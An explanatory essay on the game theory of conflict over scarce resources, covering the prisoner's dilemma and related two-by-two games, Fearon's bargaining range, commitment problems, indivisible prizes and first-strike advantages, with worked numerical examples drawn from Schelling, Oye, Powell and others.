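# Winner-take-all conflict over scarce resources, the prisoner's dilemma, and when compromise is possible

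## What separates a winner-take-all conflict from a prisoner's dilemma?

A conflict over a scarce resource arises when two sides want the same thing, there is too little of it to satisfy both, and one side's use denies it to the other. The resource may be land, water, a market or a single vacant post. In some of these conflicts, neither side has anything to gain from an agreement. In others, both sides would be better off if neither fought, yet each has a reason to fight whatever the other does. Game theorists call this second pattern a prisoner's dilemma. People often call both kinds winner-take-all, though the term suggests only the first.

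An agreement to hold back can leave both sides better off in a prisoner's dilemma, but in some other conflicts no such agreement would. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to tell these situations apart.

### The two-by-two game

In the simplest model, two players each choose between two moves, called "cooperate" and "defect". In a conflict over a resource, cooperating means holding back, and defecting means fighting for all of it. The players choose at the same time, and nobody can enforce a promise. A payoff matrix lists what each player gets in each of the four possible outcomes.

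The four payoffs have standard labels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) sets out. R, the reward, goes to each player if both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the player who cooperated gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Let 4 stand for a player's best outcome and 1 for the worst, with A's payoff first in each cell:

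| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fights | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by fighting. If B fights, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by fighting. Fighting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it does better whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so both fight and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

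Mutual fighting is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own move. Under mutual restraint, either player could improve its result from 3 to 4 by attacking, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium.

The argument depends only on how each player ranks the four outcomes. A Macmillan textbook points out that a player may despise the outcome ranked 1 and see hardly any difference among the other three, and the argument still holds. It also doesn't require comparing A's gains with B's, so the sides may differ greatly in size and in what they stand to lose.

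Both sides can end up fighting even if only one is tempted to attack. Suppose A ranks the outcomes as above, but B would prefer to hold back if A did. If B knows A's ranking and expects A to act on it, B will fight too, because fighting back gives B 2 instead of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this variant a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with military clients, had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, later added the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In his story, two suspects are held in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free. If both confess, both serve a moderate term, and if neither does, both get a token sentence. Many accounts, including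 the Macmillan textbook, also credit Tucker with the name. According to the encyclopedia's 2025 revision, the name first appeared in print in a 1957 work by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Swapping two neighbouring payoffs in the ranking T > R > P > S turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. Bruns (2018), writing on the management of shared resources, uses such swaps to map how one social dilemma can change into another. The ranking has three neighbouring pairs, so three games are one swap away from the prisoner's dilemma.

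Exchange T and R, and the result is the stag hunt, with R > T > P > S:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A fights | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) recounts the story that gives the stag hunt its name. Hunters surround a stag, and if they all keep their places, they all eat well. If one runs after a passing rabbit, he eats a little and the stag escapes through the gap. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others stay, but is better off leaving if he expects them to leave. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which no one does. Distrust is enough to produce the bad outcome, even without greed.

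Exchange P and S instead, and the game is chicken, with T > R > S > P:

| Chicken | B holds back | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A fights | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, and a collision is the worst result for both. Neither has a dominant strategy, because it is best to drive on if the other swerves and to swerve if the other drives on. Leaving aside strategies that randomise, the only equilibria are the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. Both drivers swerving is a compromise but not an equilibrium, so compromise is fragile in chicken as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, though the risk of a crash gives each driver a reason for caution that the prisoners lack.

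Exchange R and P, the two middle payoffs, and what remains is deadlock, with T > P > R > S:

| Deadlock | B holds back | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A fights | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In a deadlock, fighting is the dominant strategy, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer mutual fighting to mutual restraint. Oye's example is an arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in which both governments prefer racing to arms control. Oye argues that the word "cooperation" does not apply in such a case, because coordinating policy cannot benefit both. He also counts a game as a deadlock if only one player prefers mutual fighting, because that is enough to rule out a mutual gain.

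These are four games out of many. The Macmillan textbook counts 78 essentially different two-by-two games in which each player can rank the outcomes from best to worst. Scholars have given the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken disproportionate attention because, Oye argues, cooperation in them is desirable but not automatic.

The swaps can also happen between real rivals, changing their conflict from one game to another. Oye cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how a prisoner's dilemma may become a stag hunt if the gains from mutual cooperation grow relative to the gains from exploiting the other side.

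### The constant-sum game

In a constant-sum game the payoffs in every cell add up to the same total, so that whatever one side gains the other loses. The definition needs amounts instead of ranks. Imagine a resource of ten units and a fight that costs nothing:

| Constant-sum | B holds back | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| A fights | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Fighting is again the dominant strategy, but mutual fighting leaves neither player worse off than mutual restraint. Each gets 5 from restraint and 5 from fighting (on average, if the fight has a single winner). According to the Macmillan textbook, an equilibrium of a constant-sum game can never be worse for both players than some other outcome, because any outcome that is worse for one is better for the other. A constant-sum game therefore cannot be a prisoner's dilemma. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game in which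 the total is zero.

Few real conflicts are constant-sum, meaning that one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats pure opposition of interests as a special case, one that "would arise in a war of complete extermination, otherwise not even in war", because fighting destroys things that both sides value. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, lists many kinds of harm, including dead civilians and soldiers, lower living standards, precedents such as the use of gas that shape later wars, and the weakening of both adversaries against third countries. The victor may also have preferred the enemy alive as a future ally or subject. If mutual fighting causes any loss that mutual restraint would have prevented, the conflict is no longer constant-sum.

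Schelling does allow that parts of a war can be zero-sum. His examples are code-making and code-breaking, and search and evasion, where each side works with fixed resources and nobody is trying to influence the enemy's intentions. Such cases may be one reason intelligent people think a whole war is zero-sum. In a later preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was then writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him that until he read Schelling's work, he had not understood that a conflict could be non-zero-sum by its nature. He had known that enemies may have common interests, but had thought those interests could be separated from the conflict itself.

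### Three claims inside "winner-take-all"

"Winner-take-all" can mean that one side gets the whole prize, that the payoffs are constant-sum, or that the loser is out of the contest for good. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

Competition for a job can have a single winner without the other features of a winner-take-all conflict. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which equally qualified people apply for one post. If all are honest, they have equal chances. If only one lies, that person is sure to get the job but runs a small risk of being exposed later. If everyone lies, their chances are equal again, but they all risk exposure.

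With two applicants the payoffs are easy to write down. Let the job be worth 1 and let e be the expected cost of exposure. Then:

- T = 1 − e, for lying alone
- R = 1/2, if both are honest
- P = 1/2 − e, if both lie
- S = 0, for being honest against a liar

With e at 0.1, these payoffs are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0, which is the order of a prisoner's dilemma. The order holds for any e between 0 and 1/2. Although only one applicant can have the job, both would gain from an agreement to be honest, and the loser can still apply elsewhere.

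Two sides can compete over a fixed total without the conflict being winner-take-all. For example, two farms might share equally a canal that carries ten units of water a day. An official then moves the sluice gate, at no cost to anyone, so that one farm gets six units and the other gets four. One farm gains exactly what the other loses, but neither takes everything, and both will still be drawing water next year.

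A conflict can also eliminate the loser without giving the winner the whole prize. For example, two ferry companies might fight a price war until one goes bankrupt, and the port authority might then give half of the bankrupt company's routes to a newcomer. The survivor has permanently eliminated its rival but does not get all the routes, and both companies have lost money they could have kept.

It is clearer, then, to use "winner-take-all" only for the rule that the whole prize goes to one side, and "decisive victory" for a win that removes the rival as a contender. The claims can be true together. An election gives the whole office to one candidate and, according to the Macmillan textbook, is about as close to constant-sum as real life comes, though the loser can usually stand again. A war of extermination removes the loser, but Schelling treats it as pure conflict only if war to the finish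 has become inevitable. While the sides can still avoid such a war, they may share an interest in doing so.

Rivals can even compromise by agreeing to a winner-take-all rule. Schelling mentions rivals who play chess for a treasure, and the duel of David and Goliath, which two armies accepted in place of a bloody battle. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If they toss a fair coin and the loser stands aside while the winner takes everything, each can expect the average of 8 and 0, which is 4. Both should prefer the coin toss whenever R is less than the average of T and S, which may be the case when a resource loses most of its value if shared.

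The difficulty comes after the toss, when the loser gets 0 by standing aside but would get 1 by fighting. Schelling notes that Goliath's side did not keep its agreement.

### Two questions to ask of any conflict

We can sort these games by whether both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual fighting (R > P for each) and whether at least one side could gain by breaking that restraint (T > R for that side).

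If at least one side does not prefer mutual restraint to mutual conflict, the game is a deadlock or a constant-sum game, and an agreement to hold back would not benefit that side. If both prefer mutual restraint and neither could gain by breaking it, the game is a stag hunt, and an agreement will hold as long as each side trusts the other to keep it. If both prefer mutual restraint but at least one could gain by breaking it, an agreement would benefit both but will not hold by itself.

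A conflict is a prisoner's dilemma only if the answer to both questions is yes, but chicken also gives two yeses. The two games differ in the best reply to a rival who is certain to fight. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is to fight back, because the payoff from mutual fighting (P) is greater than the payoff from yielding to a rival who fights (S). In chicken, the best reply is to give way, so a side can win by convincing its rival that it will never yield. This tactic doesn't work in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival was going to fight anyway.

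Oye uses a slightly different pair of conditions. He also requires that both sides prefer mutual restraint, but his second condition is that T is greater than S, a looser requirement that the stag hunt also meets. Together, these conditions identify games in which the sides must coordinate to secure a mutual benefit. Comparing T with R shows whether they will be tempted to cheat after coordinating.

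Both sides fight in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and in a deadlock, so watching a fight does not show whether they would have preferred mutual restraint. The games differ only in how the players value a peace that never came about. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that scholars apply the prisoner's dilemma too readily. An analyst should first consider whether a conflict is a deadlock, and only then ask why the two sides failed to realise a common interest.

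The answer also depends on the terms of the restraint. A state that holds a tenth of a valley, and would probably win a war for the rest, has good reason to prefer war to the present border. But it may prefer peace at some other border that its neighbour could also accept.

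## Does scarcity rule out a compromise that both sides prefer?

Two sides that cannot both have all they want may still prefer a division to a fight. The state in the earlier example holds a tenth of a valley and would probably win a war for the rest. Suppose its chance of winning is 70 per cent, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the valley by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the valley to this state, far more than it holds now. Its neighbour can expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If they moved the border so that the first state held 0.7 and the neighbour 0.3, both would do better than by fighting.

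The political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave this argument its general form in *Rationalist explanations for war*. He asks why wars recur even though they are destructive. Both sides would have been better off agreeing at the start to whatever settlement ends the war, because they would have avoided the losses from fighting. This is true even if the winner thinks the war was worth fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from reaching such a settlement beforehand.

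### The bargaining range

Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, and x is the share that A would get in a peaceful settlement. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. So:

- A expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA from war, which is p − cA.
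- B expects 1 − p − cB.

A prefers peace if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers peace if its own share, 1 − x, is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to war. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war, so the range exists whenever that cost is greater than zero. In the valley, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8.

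Fearon illustrates the result with two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so neither should accept less than that. But every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than war. War would cost them $40 in total, and each of these splits is a way to share the $40 they save by not fighting.

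The costs in the formula, cA and cB, are relative to what the sides stand to gain. Two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war would do little damage. Scarcity lowers these relative costs by making the resource more valuable. If the water in a valley doubles in value while soldiers and weapons cost the same, cA and cB fall by half and the range becomes half as wide. A narrower range leaves less room for error, but scarcity of this kind can never close it.

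Fearon concludes that scholars are wrong to assume that rational states can face a deadlock, in which no agreement exists that both would prefer to war. This is consistent with Oye's example of the arms race, because in a deadlock states compare fighting with only one form of restraint. Fearon lets the terms vary, and finds that there is always some division that both sides prefer to fighting.

He uses the same reasoning against a common explanation of war, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita formalized, that war can be rational if each side expects to gain more from fighting than from peace. If the sides agree on p, their expected gains from war add up to 1 − cA − cB, while their shares in any peaceful division of the whole prize add up to 1. At least one side must therefore prefer the existing division to war. If the other prefers war, its rival would do better to offer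 it a larger share than to fight.

### Three assumptions

The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there is one true probability that A would win. The sides may not know its value, but if they are rational they know it exists, and so they know there is also a range of compromises that both prefer.

The second assumption is that neither side has a taste for risk. Loosely, each must like half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Most people are averse to large risks, and this widens the range. Suppose a player values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 and $25 is worth 5. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 5, the same as a sure $25. Two such players would prefer any split that gives each of them between $25 and $75 to an even fight for the whole $100, even if the fight cost nothing.

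If the players instead value money by its square, an even chance of $100 is worth the same as a sure $71. They cannot both get $71 out of $100, so if fighting costs them nothing, they will prefer to fight. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler, who accepts bet after bet until he can expect to lose his state and his regime. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he names Hitler as a possible exception.

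The third assumption is that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. If the only possible settlements are x = 0 and x = 1, both may lie outside the range. Scarcity can threaten this assumption more seriously than the others, because a small share of something vital may be no use to anyone.

### How private information can hide the range

Two sides may be unable to find the range of compromises that both would prefer to war, even when it exists. Suppose each player in the $100 example is certain of winning. Each then values war at $100 − $20 = $80, and no split can give both of them $80. The apparent range also closes if each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then wants at least $70 − $20 = $50, so they can only split the money evenly, which neither prefers to war.

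The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon asks how rational leaders could disagree about this. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. Military analysts in two capitals might read the same facts differently because war is so complicated, but Fearon counts that as a limit on their reasoning, so it doesn't explain why rational leaders would disagree. He concludes that they disagree because each side has private information, such as the quality of its troops or what an ally has promised.

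Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service, and its leaders knew how far their largely untested army had improved over the previous decade. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians refused because they believed such a weak country would have to settle for less.

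Japan might have avoided the war by showing Russia how strong it was. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing its plan of attack could have ruined the plan. Part of Japan's strength was that it was more likely to win if it attacked first, and a warning would have reduced this first-strike advantage.

Sides can also keep their willingness to fight private, and this can cause a war even if they agree about who would win. In another of Fearon's models, A seizes part of the prize, and B must then accept the loss or go to war. If A knows B's costs of war, it takes the most that B will give up without fighting, which is $70 in the $100 example, and there is no war.

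Now suppose that A knows only that B's cost of fighting is between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely. B will fight if A takes more than $50 plus that cost. If A takes $50, B will not fight. If A takes $60, it has a three in four chance of keeping the $60 and a one in four chance of a war worth $30 to it, for an average of $52.50. No other amount gives A a higher average, so it is rational for A to accept a 25 per cent risk of war. Taking $50 would be A's best choice only if its own cost of fighting were $40 or more.

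Asking B about its costs of fighting would not help. Whatever they are, B does best to claim that it would fight over almost anything, because A would take less if it believed this. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the answer. Fearon proves that in this model such talk leaves the overall risk of war unchanged, as long as A does not choose its demand at random.

In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written to Germany's ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government can make its threats more believable by taking steps that a less determined government would avoid, such as mobilising its army or publicly staking its reputation. But such steps are often convincing because they create a real risk of war.

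### How much private information explains

Scholars disagree about whether mutual overconfidence can explain wars between rational states. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay concluded that the idea is incoherent. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this result has little to do with optimism and comes from two assumptions they consider indefensible. The first is that a side can avoid war by imposing peace terms its opponent finds worse than war. The second is that the terms of peace cannot depend on how the sides behave in the crisis. Their objection to the first assumption, at least, seems right, because a confident opponent who gets a poor offer can attack.

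The historical evidence that private information about military strength leads to war is weaker than the theory. If it often did, we would expect leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances when an opponent refuses to back down, because the refusal suggests hidden strength. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case of this in any international crisis. But leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's determination. Fearon suggests that errors of reasoning may explain more disagreements about military strength than private information does.

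Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts uncertainty as the main reason that rational states fight, but argues that it also limits what anyone can predict. He imagines a poker game in which every player always holds the same cards. The players would soon learn each other's hands, and nobody sure of losing would bet. In ordinary poker, players bet because they are uncertain who will win, and he argues that states fight for the same reason. If leaders in a crisis cannot tell whether it will end in war, neither can scholars who know no more than they do. In his view, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and predicting which crises will become wars may be little better than guessing.

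Robert Powell, another political scientist, raises a different problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He points out that if secrets were the only obstacle, a state that fully understood its opponent would always concede enough to avoid war, however much that was. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the prize. A then expects p(1 − d) from fighting. If B concedes that much, it keeps 1 − p(1 − d). If B fights, it expects (1 − p)(1 − d), which is smaller by d. By conceding, B saves all of what the war would have destroyed, even if it has to hand over nearly the whole prize.

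Powell finds this a strange way to read the 1930s. British leaders were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims when Germany annexed Austria, and at first they tried to satisfy him with concessions. As they learned more about his aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede, and this led them to war.

Long wars are also hard to explain by secrets, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, according to figures Powell takes from later work by Fearon. Powell concludes that many wars result from a commitment problem, in which an agreement would benefit both sides but at least one would later gain by breaking it.

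Uncertainty can prevent a lasting settlement even when neither side is hiding anything. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024), a government offers rebels a share of the country's resources before a chance event raises or lowers the rebels' military strength. Both sides see the result, and either can then reject the offer and fight. To guarantee peace, the offer must satisfy the rebels when they are strongest and the government when the rebels are weakest.

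Suppose the resources are worth 100, a war would destroy 40, and the two sides are equally strong on average. If chance could raise either side's probability of winning to at most 80 per cent, neither could expect more than 0.8 × 60 = 48 from fighting, so an equal split is safe. If chance could raise it to 90 per cent, either side could come to expect 0.9 × 60 = 54. No split gives both sides 54, so none can guarantee peace. Taylor also finds that once uncertainty is high enough, the government stops trying to guarantee peace and offers the rebels less as uncertainty grows. The result depends on the sides being unable to renegotiate without violence. If they could agree on a new split after each change in strength, there would always be a split that both preferred to war.

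### When a share is worthless

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle lead rational states to war, but he doubts that many disputes involve one. Most disputes have several parts, and states can pay each other or trade concessions on other matters. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If there are only two possible outcomes, the sides can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

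Sometimes states do not try any of this. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, and presumably nobody suggested that the two candidates reign in alternate years. Fearon argues that domestic politics and convention, rather than the nature of a throne, ruled out such an arrangement. Powell cites similar work on territory. Stacie Goddard argues that whether land seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it, and Ron Hassner argues that disputed land comes to seem indivisible as the dispute drags on.

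Physical need is a more serious obstacle to compromise. Suppose a drought leaves 100 units of water for two towns, and each needs 60 to survive. The whole supply is worth 100 to a town, and any share below 60 is worth nothing. Fighting lowers each town's payoff by 20, and each has an even chance of winning.

| Outcome | Value to each town |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 0 |
| Fight | 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 |
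| Fair lottery that both respect | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |

An equal split gives each town 50 units of water, and nobody survives. An unequal split can save at most one town, and the other would rather fight. If dividing the water is the only alternative to war, the towns are in a deadlock.

The water can be divided in any proportion, but neither town prefers half of it to an even chance of getting all of it. The survival threshold therefore violates Fearon's second assumption, because it makes even cautious people willing to gamble. Compensation may not help either. The winning town could keep 60 units and give away 40, but the other town cannot live on 40. Money would help only if the losing town could buy water elsewhere.

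A fair lottery is better for both towns than war, because each has the same even chance of survival and neither suffers the losses of fighting. So scarcity doesn't rule out an agreement that both towns prefer to war, even though it prevents them from sharing the water.

Powell makes this argument for any indivisible prize. War gives the prize to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, and destroys a fraction d of its value. The sides could draw lots with the same probabilities and destroy nothing. A would expect p of the prize's value instead of p(1 − d), and B would expect 1 − p instead of (1 − p)(1 − d). The same argument works for sides that like risk, since the draw offers them the same gamble without the destruction. So even where Fearon's second and third assumptions fail, there is still an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting.

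The loser of the lottery may not accept the result. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. Both parties may prefer arbitration to an expensive trial, but it is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. He concludes that the underlying problem is the sides' inability to commit to the outcome of the draw, and that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war.

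In the example of the two towns, the town that loses the draw gets nothing if it accepts the result. If it attacks and has an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, so it attacks. Both towns can foresee that war would follow the lottery, so holding it is no better for them than going straight to war.

The loser will accept the lottery's result without outside enforcement only if its chance of winning a fight, multiplied by 100, is less than the cost of 20, which means a chance below one in five. Before the draw, this can't be true of both towns, because their chances of winning add up to 1. A lottery between equals therefore needs no enforcement only if winning the draw makes a town much stronger, perhaps because it can occupy and fortify the wells before the other can respond.

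If one town is much stronger from the start, the weaker one may accept losing the draw, but the stronger one won't. A town with a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight would expect to gain 90 − 20 = 70 by attacking after it lost the draw. Weighting the lottery in its favour makes it less likely to lose, but no more willing to accept a loss.

Even the figure of 20 may be optimistic. A town that will die without water has little reason to save its soldiers or equipment. If it would lose almost nothing by attacking that it wouldn't lose anyway, almost any chance of winning is enough to make it attack. So when need is extreme, there is still an agreement that both towns prefer, but the town that loses the draw no longer has its main reason to keep it. The towns would need outside enforcement or some way to bind themselves before the draw.

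### Does scarcity make people fight more?

Whether a compromise exists is a separate question from how hard people will fight without one. In *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, Grossman and Mendoza (2002) show that it is hard to derive from standard economic assumptions that scarcity makes people fight more, even though this seems obvious. They use "appropriative competition" to mean the time and effort that people spend on taking resources, whether through a peaceful scramble, under threat of force or by violence.

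Scarcity has two opposite effects on how hard people compete. When there is less food, each unit is worth more to a hungry person, but an hour spent competing wins fewer units. In a common model, where satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the two effects cancel. If food halves, each unit is worth twice as much but an hour of competing wins half as many, so people compete just as hard in a famine as in a year of plenty. In some other models, scarcity makes people compete less because the prize is no longer worth the effort.

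Grossman and Mendoza get the expected result by adding survival. In their model a large population competes for a common pool of resources, and each person's share equals that person's share of the total effort. Below a starvation threshold nobody survives to the next period. Above it, each extra unit of consumption improves the chance of survival, but by less and less. The fraction of time that each person spends competing is

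R = (α + q′(E) × E × V) / γ

up to a maximum of 1. E is the amount of resources per person, and α and γ are the weights people give to consumption and leisure. V is the value of being alive in the next period, and q′(E) is how much one more unit of consumption improves the chance of getting there.

Scarcity raises R if q′(E) × E grows as E shrinks. When resources fall by half, for example, the amount that one more unit adds to the chance of survival must more than double. Suppose α = 1, γ = 4 and V = 5, and that at E = 4 one more unit raises the chance of survival by 0.05. People then spend (1 + 0.05 × 4 × 5) / 4 = 50 per cent of their time competing. If E falls to 2 and one more unit now raises the chance of survival by 0.2, they spend (1 + 0.2 × 2 × 5) / 4 = 75 per cent. If it raises the chance by only 0.1, they still spend 50 per cent. If survival did not depend on consumption, they would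 spend 25 per cent at either level of resources.

The condition is most plausible near starvation, where a little more food can keep someone alive. When resources become scarce enough in the model, people spend all their time competing. A temporary shortage has a stronger effect than a permanent one, because people who expect better times have more reason to stay alive.

For the same reason, the prospect of future abundance makes people compete harder now. If resources are scarce enough now, people can lose more from the extra effort than they gain from the better future. Grossman and Mendoza call this a "paradox of anticipated abundance", and it happens when q′(E) × E is greater than the probability of surviving to enjoy that future.

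A history of Easter Island by the economists James Brander and M. Scott Taylor has been cited as an example of scarcity leading to conflict. In their account, the population peaked around 1400. Over the next century, the island's palms ran out, food consumption fell, the islanders carved fewer statues, and a period of violent conflict began. This order of events is consistent with scarcity leading to conflict, but a single case cannot show that scarcity caused the violence.

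Other economists have found that scarcity's effect on conflict depends on circumstances. *The role of markets and preferences on resource conflicts* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2018) traces the usual finding, that richer resources bring more conflict, to assumptions about markets and about what people want. A later version (Dickson et al., 2021) points to fights over communal land in Ethiopia and Kenya, which happen when drought has made the land less fertile. Models in which a smaller prize always reduces the incentive to fight cannot explain these cases.

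In Grossman and Mendoza's model, scarcity makes people compete harder, which increases what they could save by agreeing to hold back. Everyone in the model is identical, so everyone competes equally hard and gets an equal share, E. If they all competed half as hard, they would each get the same share and have more time for other things. But anyone who competed a little harder than the rest would get a larger share, so the agreement would not hold by itself. The model also assumes that an equal share gives everyone some chance of survival. If it did not, an equal division would leave nobody alive, as with the two towns.

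## When does a contest over a scarce resource become a prisoner's dilemma?

Two players who can split $100, or fight for it at a cost of $20 each, both do better with an even split than with an even fight. That comparison assumes that a player's chance of winning is the same whoever attacks first. If surprise improves the attacker's odds, a player may do even better than splitting by attacking while the other holds back. The contest can then become a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much a fight costs and what the victim of an attack can do.

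### The $100 contest with a surprise attack

Suppose that a player who attacks while the other is holding back wins the whole $100 with probability 0.8. If both attack at once, each has an even chance. Any attack starts a fight, which costs each player an amount c, and if nobody attacks they keep $50 each. The four payoffs are then:

- T = 80 − c, for attacking a player who holds back
- R = 50, if both hold back
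- P = 50 − c, if both attack
- S = 20 − c, for holding back while the other attacks

| Cost to each player | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 | Constant-sum |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 | −20 | Stag hunt |

When attacking costs $20, each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings $60 instead of $50 if the other player holds back, and $30 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack and get $30 each, although each would have gotten $50 if both had held back.

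When fighting costs $40, attacking a peaceful player brings $40, less than keeping the peace would, so neither player has a reason to attack first. But a player who expects an attack does better to attack too, gaining $10 instead of losing $20. When fighting costs nothing, the contest is constant-sum, so the players would save nothing by holding back.

All three rows have the same prize and winner-take-all rule, and differ only in the cost of fighting. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma if fighting costs something (c > 0) and T is greater than R (80 − c > 50), so c must be more than zero and less than $30. Near the bottom of that range, the dilemma still exists but hardly matters. If a fight costs each player $1, both are strongly tempted to attack, but each would save only $1 if both held back.

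### The first-strike condition

A different split might remove the temptation to attack, and Fearon works out when one exists. Let pf be the probability that A wins if A attacks first, and ps the probability that A wins if B attacks first. The first-strike advantage is pf − ps. As before, x is A's share of a prize of size 1, and cA and cB are the costs of fighting.

- A has no reason to attack if x is at least pf − cA.
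- B has no reason to attack if 1 − x is at least 1 − ps − cB, which means that x is at most ps + cB.

A split can satisfy both only if pf − cA is no greater than ps + cB. Rearranging gives Fearon's condition: no peace can enforce itself when

pf − ps > cA + cB

No split is safe if the first-strike advantage is greater than the two sides' combined costs. In the $100 contest, the first-strike advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the prize, or $60, and the combined costs are 2c. So no split is safe if c is less than $30, the same boundary as before.

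If fighting costs $20, each player needs at least $60 to accept peace, so $100 is not enough for both. If it costs $40, each needs at least $40, so any split that gives each player between $40 and $60 is safe. Without the surprise attack, each would need only $10 at that cost.

When one side is stronger, an uneven split may prevent a fight that an even split would not. Suppose A and B are contesting $100, and fighting costs each side $30. A wins with probability 0.9 if it attacks first, 0.7 if both attack and 0.5 if B attacks first. A would reject an even split, because attacking first gives it an expected 90 − 30 = $60 rather than $50. B expects 50 − 30 = $20 from attacking first. Some splits can still satisfy both sides, because the first-strike advantage of 90 − 50 = $40 is less than the combined $60 cost of fighting. If they agree on $70 for A and $30 for B, neither gains by attacking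 first, and the contest becomes a stag hunt.

Even if the first-strike condition holds, both sides prefer some agreements to war. They cannot both strike first, so a war always leaves them with less in total than peace. But with no one to enforce an agreement, neither can trust the other to keep it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. He argues that the prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

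For the contest to become a prisoner's dilemma, attacking first has to improve the odds of winning. Suppose surprise leaves the odds even but cuts the attacker's cost from $20 to $5. Attacking a peaceful player is worth $50 − $5 = $45, which is still less than the $50 from an even split. According to Fearon, cheaper attacks narrow the range of safe agreements but don't create a commitment problem.

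Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every agreement. In July 1914 European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they did not reason that one side would have to attack no matter how they settled their disputes. They had also all been living at peace with the same military technology. They began to worry about striking first late in the crisis, and the political disadvantages of starting the war counted against doing so to the end. Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages leave fewer safe agreements, which makes other obstacles, such as private information, harder to overcome.

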